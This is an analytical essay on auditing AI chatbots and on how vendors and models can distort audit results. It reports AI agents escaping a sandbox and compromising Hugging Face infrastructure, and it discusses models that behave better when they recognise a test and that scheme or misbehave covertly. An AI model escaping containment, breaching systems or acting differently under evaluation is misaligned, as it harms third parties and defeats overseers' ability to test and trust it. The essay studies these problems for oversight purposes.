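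Questions about causes are harder, although volunteers can rule some causes out. If a model's weights are public, volunteers can send the same request to a downloaded copy and to the vendor's own chatbot. If only the chatbot refuses, the vendor has probably added a filter or a system prompt. If both refuse, the cause is more likely to be training, but replies alone won't show whether the vendor trained the model to refuse or the refusal came from patterns in its training text. In an earlier exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data found an objective that researchers had hidden in it, while a team with only API access did not. This result is unsurprising, but a single exercise is limited evidence.

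Volunteers also have to assume that the answers they receive are genuine. The second audit suggests that if a vendor carefully falsifies a yes-or-no answer, volunteers cannot detect this from the answer alone.

Volunteer auditors can't test an unreleased model. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face had worked out that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but it did not know which model was behind them until OpenAI came forward. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

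Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues from this case that outsiders who test only the final version of a model will miss dangers that arise during training or inside the company. Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside the vendor. It is right about this breach. But the public uses the final version, and inspecting an earlier prototype does not help a person who gets bad pension advice from a chatbot.

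### An inquiry on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the breach. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from the evaluator METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked with METR under contract. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. They could address seven agreed questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. One question, which OpenAI had requested, was whether the benchmark the agents were attempting had contributed to their behaviour.

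The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. A sceptical outsider would particularly want these questions answered. The researchers also couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

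Within those limits, the researchers saw far more than any volunteer could. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The first set was about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers drew attention to gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a second set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first. OpenAI deserves credit for this, and it also suggests that an evaluator who can publicly describe missing evidence has some leverage to obtain it.

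METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits, around fifty times SpeechMap's estimated computing costs to date. It needed the credits to run AI agents, which did much of the analysis because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied to protect the others, but admits it might not have noticed.

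OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

METR writes in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with AI companies, that it was worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future, and that these considerations affected some of its decisions while drafting and editing. It stands by its findings. Few evaluators make such an honest admission, but the footnote may matter more than the redactions, because readers can't tell which sentences would have been blunter. SpeechMap's developer doesn't depend on such invitations, so has no need to soften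 criticism to keep them.

METR also could not have insisted on coming. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not even trigger California's reporting law for AI developers, which defines serious incidents narrowly.

### Evaluators inside the company

By autumn 2026 some vendors were giving evaluators internal access before anything had gone wrong. In October Anthropic started giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and a place to work, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analyses, according to the Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026).

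The older terms were formally stricter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed part of Anthropic's August report under terms that let the company block their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the researchers had worked only from the report itself.

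METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, but this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The report examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a commercially sensitive subject, which may explain much of the difference between the two reports. Deeper access also makes redactions more likely in general, because evaluators who see more secrets will have more evidence that they can't publish.

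OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In November the company announced four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each has a defined task; METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward.

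Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the group's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce staff approved by OpenAI have six weeks to review some of the company's internal tests. They will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. The public will therefore learn only about released models, which outsiders can already test to some extent. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

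Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

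Goodfire's work is harder to call an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but says it does not keep Altman's promise. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

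Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence a reader can place in the findings. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 1 was the best anyone was doing in January 2026. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risks across the company. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues considered Levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. METR's position at Anthropic seems closer to Level 2 than OpenAI's pilots do, because each pilot covers only part of the company's work and OpenAI decides on requests for more access.

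The scale suits volunteers poorly. They hardly rely on the vendor's claims, which should count in their favour, but they can examine almost nothing beyond the products the vendor sells.

Volunteer auditors have an advantage in what they can publish. SpeechMap does not have to show its results to a vendor beforehand or negotiate over wording. Its evidence is replies it has already bought, so it has no company secrets to remove, and a reader who doubts a grade can read the reply. A reader who doubts METR's conclusions about Anthropic can see that evidence is missing but cannot inspect it. A vendor that dislikes SpeechMap's findings could close SpeechMap's account, but this would not remove what SpeechMap had already published.

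EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work. Anyone can resend the Oversight Board's requests, but repeating METR's work at Anthropic would require the same access.

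## How vendors can distort the result

An auditor can make no mistakes and still publish a misleading result, because the vendor controls the system under test. The vendor can recognise the tester and make the system behave better during the test. It can submit a special version, or test many versions in private and publish only the best score. It can also fix only the faults that the test would find.

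All of these have happened, but it usually takes an admission or internal documents to establish whether the company meant to mislead anyone.

### Recognising the tester

Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software checked whether the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure matched the official test procedure. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

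A small university study exposed the difference. In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, hired a laboratory at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emit on the road. It wanted evidence to press European regulators for stricter limits (CarAdvice, *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*). Five people tested three cars (Green Car Reports, *These engineers uncovered the VW diesel emission scandal*). One Volkswagen exceeded the American limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20 (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). The study cost either $50,000 (Morgan, *West Virginia Engineer Presented VW Emissions Findings a Year Ago*, 2015) or $70,000 (Ewing, *Researchers Who Exposed VW Gain Little Reward From Success*, 2016).

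In 2014 the engineers made public that the cars polluted far more on the road than in official tests, though they had not found the software. By September 2015 Volkswagen had admitted installing it in nearly half a million cars, so the company's intent is not in doubt, according to Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*. In 1998 the same laboratory had already found that more than 1.1 million trucks with similar devices were passing factory inspections and then polluting much more than the law allowed (Claims Journal, 2015).

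A volunteer can copy the laboratory's method, which was to use the product as a customer would and compare the result with the official one. For a chatbot, that means asking the same questions from an ordinary customer account. The comparison fails if the vendor can recognise the second test too.

Meta's ad library is a more disputed case. The library is a public, searchable database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and in 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reprints a Reuters investigation based on internal Meta documents. According to Reuters, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most to find scams. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent.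 Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days of the exercise. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing. Japan did not impose the advertiser identity checks that Meta had feared, which Meta estimated would cost about $2 billion to introduce worldwide.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading, because Meta also removed the advertisements from its platforms. He added that fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams on the platforms. The deletions did protect some users. But if Meta searches mainly for the words that regulators use, scams that use other words stay up, and regulators can no longer learn much about those scams from their own searches.

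The evidence of intent is strong. The documents describe an effort to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and Meta later built lists of keywords for other countries "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". In December 2026 the European Union told Meta to overhaul how it handles scam advertisements or risk a fine (ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026)). That warning concerns scam advertisements in general, so it does not settle the dispute over the searches.

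Other discrepancies may be accidents. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues mention two involving Meta in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025). Scientists found inconsistencies in data the company had supplied for research, and critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently during a study of political polarisation than it had before. Both could have misled the researchers, but neither shows that Meta intended to mislead them.

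An AI vendor could easily recognise some volunteer audits. SpeechMap, for example, publishes its requests, so a vendor could compare incoming messages with the list. The Volkswagen and Meta cases show that large companies will do this kind of thing when enough money is at stake, but they are not evidence that an AI vendor has done it to a volunteer. Volunteers have an advantage over regulators, who generally have to tell a company about an audit in advance, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out.

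### How few answers a vendor has to change

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how much a vendor must cheat to pass a test of equal treatment. In their setup, the auditor sends a list of cases to a model that answers yes or no, then compares the rates of "yes" for two groups. The vendor passes if the gap is no bigger than an agreed tolerance. The vendor knows which cases are in the audit and can change any of the answers.

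In a group of 200 people, changing one answer moves the group's rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. One change has the most effect in the smaller group. To pass, the vendor therefore has to change at least this many answers, rounded up:

(|gap| − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

Suppose the audit has 400 queries, half from each group, and the gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.01. The vendor needs to change only 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers to hide the excess. If the excess is 0.10, it needs to change 20. If the smaller group supplies only 40 of the 400 queries, 4 changes could hide the same 0.10 excess.

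The two false answers in the example matter mainly when a regulator applies a strict pass mark, because they can then turn a fail into a pass. They would hardly change the conclusion of someone who publishes the gap with its margin of error. Even when every answer is honest, that margin is about 10 points for an audit of this size if both groups' rates are near 50%.

An auditor can try to catch false answers by including check queries, for which the true answer is already known. One way to get these is to put the same cases to the vendor's public service beforehand. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of catching the vendor as:

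1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here n is the number of queries in the audit, m is the number of answers the vendor changes, k is the number of check queries, and q is the probability that the vendor can't tell a check query from the others. Each check query has a probability of qm/n of exposing a false answer, so (1 − qm/n)^k is the probability that none of them does.

With 400 queries, 20 check queries and a vendor that can't recognise any of the check queries (q = 1), the auditor would catch two false answers about 9.5% of the time. This rises to 64% for 20 false answers and 88% for 40. Check queries are therefore good at exposing large deceptions, which would also mislead readers most.

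The formula suits a model that always gives the same answer to the same question. Chatbots' answers can vary, so a single mismatch proves nothing, and an auditor would have to send each check query many times through both routes and compare the refusal rates. Without outside answers to compare, a volunteer has almost no chance of detecting distortion, since Goyal and colleagues' probes did no better than guessing when given only yes-or-no replies.

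### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit set inside a larger one. For example, the auditor and the vendor might agree on a list of 2,000 cases. The vendor runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers in a form it can't alter later. The auditor then chooses 400 at random and collects those answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching items from a database without its owner learning which ones. Because the vendor doesn't know which 400 answers count, it would have to cheat across the whole list.

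The auditor still sees only 400 answers, so the vendor reveals no more about its model than in an ordinary audit. The method is also fast enough to use, since fetching an item took less than four seconds even from the largest database the researchers tried.

They tested the idea on three existing datasets, including ProPublica's data on the COMPAS risk scores. To hide half of the racial gap in an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, the vendor had to change 39 answers. When the auditor hid the audit set among 2,778 cases, the vendor had to change 156. With 20 check queries, hiding the set raised the auditor's chance of catching the vendor from 37% to 60%. It helped much less with a dataset of online hate speech, where the smaller language group made up only 8% of the cases and the chance of detection rose from 0.6% to 1.1%.

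These improvements depend on how much risk the vendor will accept. Godinot and colleagues assumed that it wanted an 80% chance of passing. A random selection of cases can come out worse than the full list, so such a vendor needs a safety margin. In all seven of their comparisons, this meant removing the entire gap instead of half. A vendor willing to accept roughly even odds of passing could remove half the gap across the full list. It would then change the same proportion of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the check queries would be no more likely to expose it. However, it would fail the audit about half the time, which is itself a deterrent.

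The larger obstacle for volunteers is that the method needs the vendor to answer all the cases on the list and run the retrieval system. Volunteers can only ask for this, while a regulator might be able to order it. The researchers designed the method with regulators in mind.

Volunteers can still benefit from not telling vendors how they will judge answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a vendor who knows which answers an auditor would consider plausible can always find answers that look both fair and honest, provided such answers exist. If none existed, the auditor would already know that the model was unfair. An auditor who judges plausibility against a private set of labelled examples has a chance of noticing answers that differ too much from the labels.

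This conflicts with the openness that makes SpeechMap easy to check, because vendors know exactly what to prepare for when every request is public. A reasonable compromise is to publish most requests and keep back a random portion, much as Epoch AI kept some FrontierMath problems from OpenAI. But the private portion doesn't stay completely secret, because the vendor receives each request when the auditor sends it.

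### Submitting a special version

Consumer testers buy products in shops partly so that manufacturers can't send them a specially prepared sample. Chatbot Arena, LMArena's voting site, relied on vendors to supply some of the models it tested.

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, including Maverick. The version of Maverick in the Arena ranking was not the one the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said the ranked version was customised "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the public version to the site and changed their rules.

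Meta must have customised the model on purpose, but whether it intended to deceive anyone is less clear. The name on the site included the word "Experimental", which was a partial disclosure. The operators said that Meta's interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", without accusing it of dishonesty. Whatever Meta intended, the ranking misled users because it applied to a model they could not download.

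Volunteers who pay for the same API as everyone else largely avoid being sent to a different model, because the vendor would first have to recognise them. Changing the ordinary product is different. When xAI rewrote Grok's system prompt, the new score applied to a version that customers could use.

### Publishing the best of many

Vendors could also test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under false names before choosing which to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected a sample of the site's comparisons from January to March 2025 and worked out which companies were behind these models. They counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. The site published scores only for models the public could use, so the scores of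 the others stayed private.

A vendor that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score can raise its score even if all the versions are equally good. Every score is partly luck, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked. The standard error is the typical size of that luck. The highest of several scores will usually be one that was lucky.

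Suppose the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve. The probability that one score is less than x standard errors above its true value is Φ(x), so the probability that all N scores are is Φ(x)^N. The average boost from publishing the highest, in standard errors, is therefore:

∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve and the integral runs over all values of x.

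Singh and colleagues provide a way to convert this into points on the Arena's scale. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model from Cohere, where several of the researchers worked. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard error of each score is about 11 points.

| Equally good versions tested | Average boost in standard errors | Boost if the standard error is 11 points |
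|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few versions, and going from 10 to 27 adds only about five points. But five points can matter because the ranking is crowded, with four other models between the two identical copies of Aya Vision.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the two copies overlap, so the difference between their scores was only noise. This is correct, since the scores of two identical models, each with a standard error of 11 points, would differ by about 12 points on average, and a difference of 17 is not unusual. But the objection doesn't answer the criticism, because a vendor that picks its highest score is taking advantage of this noise.

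LMArena has a stronger case when it disputes the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues estimate in one place that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures come from a simulation in which they chose how much the versions varied, and LMArena complained that this choice determined the answer. LMArena estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This fits the formula if the standard error is about 5 points, which is plausible because the standard error shrinks as votes accumulate.

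The boost fades only slowly as new visitors vote, although LMArena also argues that it disappears. If half of a model's votes date from before the vendor chose it, half of the boost remains. LMArena promised that if a vendor had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release. Under LMArena's existing practice, a score could appear after 2,000 votes, so a model that had only just qualified would still have half of its boost when it lost the mark. A vendor that tested exactly 10 versions would get no mark, despite an average boost of 1.5 standard errors.

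When the versions really differ, some of the increase is deserved. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Aya Vision model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Releasing the higher-scoring version would probably have given people a model they preferred, at least if their tastes resembled those of the Arena's visitors. LMArena is right that helping vendors find their best model is useful, but the vendor still needs fresh votes to measure how good that model is.

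The table's figures also depend on each version's luck being independent. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so they give the vendor fewer chances at a lucky score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimated that 27 related versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. This matters most when every version answers the same fixed questions. On Chatbot Arena, each version faces different visitors, so the luck is probably more independent.

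Yang and Chen also examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed questions. They tested 394 cases in which one company's model ranked just above another's. In only three was the difference large enough to rule out chance by an ordinary statistical test, before any allowance for hidden versions. For most neighbouring models, chance alone is enough reason to ignore the order, and selection makes little difference.

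No one has shown that Meta meant to mislead people by testing 27 versions. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they do not know whether Meta released the version that scored highest. LMArena says its rules had allowed private testing since March 2024 and any company could do it. Singh and colleagues reply that academic laboratories tested no private models in the period they studied, and suspect that only some companies knew they could enter several. Both sides had a stake in the argument. Cohere competes with the companies that Singh and colleagues criticised, and LMArena was defending its ranking's reputation.

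Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score, including those for unreleased versions, and to limit each company to perhaps three private tests at a time. Yang and Chen want leaderboard operators to ask each vendor for the number of candidates it tested and a record showing that it settled on the list before seeing any results. They accept that a declared number alone would not prove much.

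Vendors can't choose which results SpeechMap publishes, because it tests models after their release and vendors can't withdraw bad scores. But its requests are public, so a vendor could privately test a dozen candidate models on them and release the one that does best.

### Fixing only what the test covers

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which tests cars for American insurers, introduced a crash test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. Many new cars failed (The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017)). Thirteen manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these earned the top rating of "good". The published ratings made the test look very successful.

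Four years later, IIHS took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side (*Small overlap gap*, 2016). Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. The Toyota RAV4 did worst. Its structure was pushed in 13 inches further than in the driver's-side test, and the passenger door opened. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front*, Toyota had strengthened the driver's side of that model after its 2013 redesign, but not the passenger's side.

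Toyota's engineers must have known which side they had strengthened, but this does not show that they were trying to deceive anyone. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more cars quickly. Protecting the driver's side also helps more often, because many cars on the road have no front passenger. Some of the difference between the sides may be unavoidable, since the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals help brace the driver's side. The ratings were accurate for the side IIHS had tested, but a buyer would have been wrong to assume that they applied to the whole car.

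IIHS also repeated an older test, which uses 40% of the car's front, on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4. This time both did well. Safety organisations in countries where people drive on the left run the older test on that side, so a manufacturer that sells worldwide has to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the newer test. AI auditors could get a similar benefit by asking different questions about the same subject, because a vendor would find it harder to satisfy all of them with one narrow fix.

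IIHS added a passenger's-side test in 2017. For roof strength, it already had a cheaper solution, choosing the side at random (Mays, in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*). This works much like hiding an audit set in a larger one, but it doesn't require the manufacturer's help because the tester has the car.

An AI vendor could make an equally narrow fix by training its model on an auditor's published requests. The model might then write the satirical poem the auditor asks for but still refuse to write a comic sketch about the same politician. Auditors can check for this by making new requests on the same subjects. A much lower score on the new requests would suggest a narrow fix but would not show that it was deliberate, because a vendor honestly trying to correct a fault may train on the examples it has been given and get an improvement that doesn't extend much beyond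 them.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may also act differently because something in the request resembles a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, stress that the term doesn't require a model to be aware in any philosophical sense. An auditor needs to know whether the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use.

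Unlike Volkswagen's software, this can happen without the vendor planning or wanting it. It can also harm the vendor, which relies on its own tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. But the effect on an outside audit could be similar, because the model could look better in tests than it is for customers.

Vishwarupe and colleagues collect several published measurements of test recognition and its effects. Anthropic examined the inside of one of its models and found signs that it recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a popular programming benchmark, 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour, and less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, suppressing the models' reasoning about being tested made them misbehave covertly more often. This is stronger evidence that test recognition affects behaviour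 than the recognition rates are, because a model could recognise a test without acting differently.

Auditors can't rely on a model to say when it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models with public weights. In all six, the researchers could use the model's internal activations to distinguish test questions from ordinary users' messages better than chance. Yet when the models answered a set of test questions, at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The test questions and users' messages also differed in subject and style, so the researchers may partly have been detecting those differences in the activations.

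Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned. Statements that the model was being tested appeared so often in its output that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Declining is awkward for a contracted evaluator, but better than issuing a verdict that readers would take as reassurance.

A model that gives dangerous advice during a test is capable of giving such advice, whether or not it recognised the test. Estimates of how often it does so are less reliable, and a finding that a model is safe can be badly wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes in 5% of tests, when the acceptable limit is 10%. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often in ordinary use, the true rate is 25%, and the model should have failed.

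Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score can't distinguish a model that behaves well at random in half of all situations from one that behaves well only in the half that look like tests. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help. The auditor has to compare the same behaviour in requests that look like tests and in requests that look like ordinary use.

Volunteer audits of refusals are probably less exposed to this problem than tests for deception, because ordinary customers also ask chatbots for political speeches and rude limericks. An elaborate scenario in which a model has the chance to sabotage its employer looks much more like a test. But this is only how the requests look to a person, and volunteers cannot check how a closed model classifies them without access to its activations.

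## Whether another tester would get the same result

Even when the vendor behaves honestly, an auditor can publish a result that nobody else would get. Other testers can check an audit by reanalysing the answers the auditor saved, sending the same questions to the same system again, or designing their own test to see whether it leads to the same conclusion. An audit can pass one check and fail another. For example, if the questions are flawed, carefully repeating the test will lead to the same wrong conclusion.

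### Had ChatGPT got worse?

In mid-2023 many AI enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had deteriorated since its release. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove them right. The paper compared snapshots of the model, which are fixed versions that OpenAI had saved, from March and June. In one test, the model had to say whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime, and the June snapshot did far worse than the March one.

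Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, found that the first version of the paper was flawed because all 500 of its test numbers were prime. They tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March snapshot also called almost all of these prime, while the June snapshot called almost all of them composite. On their account, GPT-4 had been guessing in both months, and only its guess had changed.

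Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June snapshot labelled about 99% of the numbers composite, so it got nearly all the composites right but only about 2% of the primes.

An accuracy of 84% in March is hard to explain by guessing, but the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, so a model couldn't get the answer from the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test. Both teams' results can therefore be right, though this doesn't prove that GPT-4 was following the same rule.

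GPT-4's behaviour had changed. When told to think step by step, it gave replies averaging 638 characters in March but only 4 in June, because it had stopped writing out any steps. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw this change and disputed only that the model had lost an ability, since a vendor can change how a model answers through cheap extra training without removing what it can do. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were improving or declining.

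Narayanan and Kapoor could check the paper because its authors had published their prompts and the models' answers, and because OpenAI still offered both snapshots. At the time, OpenAI kept snapshots available for only a few months. Once it retired one, outsiders could still reanalyse the old answers but could not test that snapshot with new prompts.

### The same name for a different model

Some model names don't refer to a fixed snapshot, so the vendor can update the model behind the name without telling anyone. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's API in October 2025 and compared their results with those another project, Spiral-Bench, had obtained under the same model name in August. In both tests, another model played a user with delusions, conspiracy theories or pseudo-scientific ideas. GPT-5 graded the replies for bad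 behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion, and good behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. In August there was about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed.

Different teams ran the two tests, so a difference in set-up could explain some of the reversal. But ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same two tests, so a silent update is the more likely explanation. The August result still describes what OpenAI was selling in August, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a model can change this much overnight.

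Research assistants also pasted conversations by hand into the ChatGPT app. OpenAI says it provides these API models so that researchers can evaluate how the app's models behave. Yet ChatGPT-4o behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API as in the app, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app. ChatGPT-5 behaved worse in the app, though the gap was smaller. An auditor who used only the API would therefore have exaggerated how much ChatGPT had improved from one model to the next. The study covered only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

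### Asking the same questions every fortnight

An auditor who keeps asking the same questions has a better chance of noticing an unannounced update. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that does this automatically. Every two weeks it prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues. It uses the same saved revision of each article, so a new refusal can't be due to an edit. Average refusal rates in September 2025 ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

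Early that month GPT-5 began refusing two articles on abortion, having refused none before, and GPT-4.1 soon began refusing three. OpenAI had announced no change. To see whether chance could explain the new refusals, the researchers sent four of the prompts to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

| Article | Result in the regular runs | Outright refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
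| Abortion | Refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

The article on anti-abortion movements had a refusal rate of about 75%, but the regular runs had recorded no refusal. At that rate, a single request has about a one in four chance of not being refused.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues conclude that refusals of abortion articles probably did increase. The repeat tests support this only in part, because they measured GPT-4.1 after the change and nobody had sent the prompts 100 times before it for comparison. For GPT-5, the only evidence of an increase is one reply to each of two articles. The researchers note that Texas was passing a law on abortion pills that week but accept that any link is speculation.

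They also report that GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks. Each topic started with ten articles, so the rise may reflect only about four articles, and the researchers don't mention repeating the test on them.

Repeating a test matters more for some models than for others. GPT-4.1 refused 173 of the articles on some dates and answered them on others. DeepSeek did this with only seven articles in English and three in Chinese, so a single reply from DeepSeek is a much better guide to its next reply than one from GPT-4.1.

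The tracker's method also changed on 15 August, when the researchers began shortening articles that a GPT model had refused as too long and trying again, so earlier refusal rates are not strictly comparable with later ones. They detect most refusals by searching for phrases they collected in each model's first run. If a model began to word its refusals differently, it would seem to refuse less often.

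Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends that auditors first measure the noise with a "null test", which samples the same unchanged model twice. Any difference between the two samples must be noise, so the auditor should attribute a later difference to a change in the model only if it is clearly larger. In Kaplan's tests, most of the noise came from the model rather than the judge, so asking more questions would improve precision more than finding a better judge.

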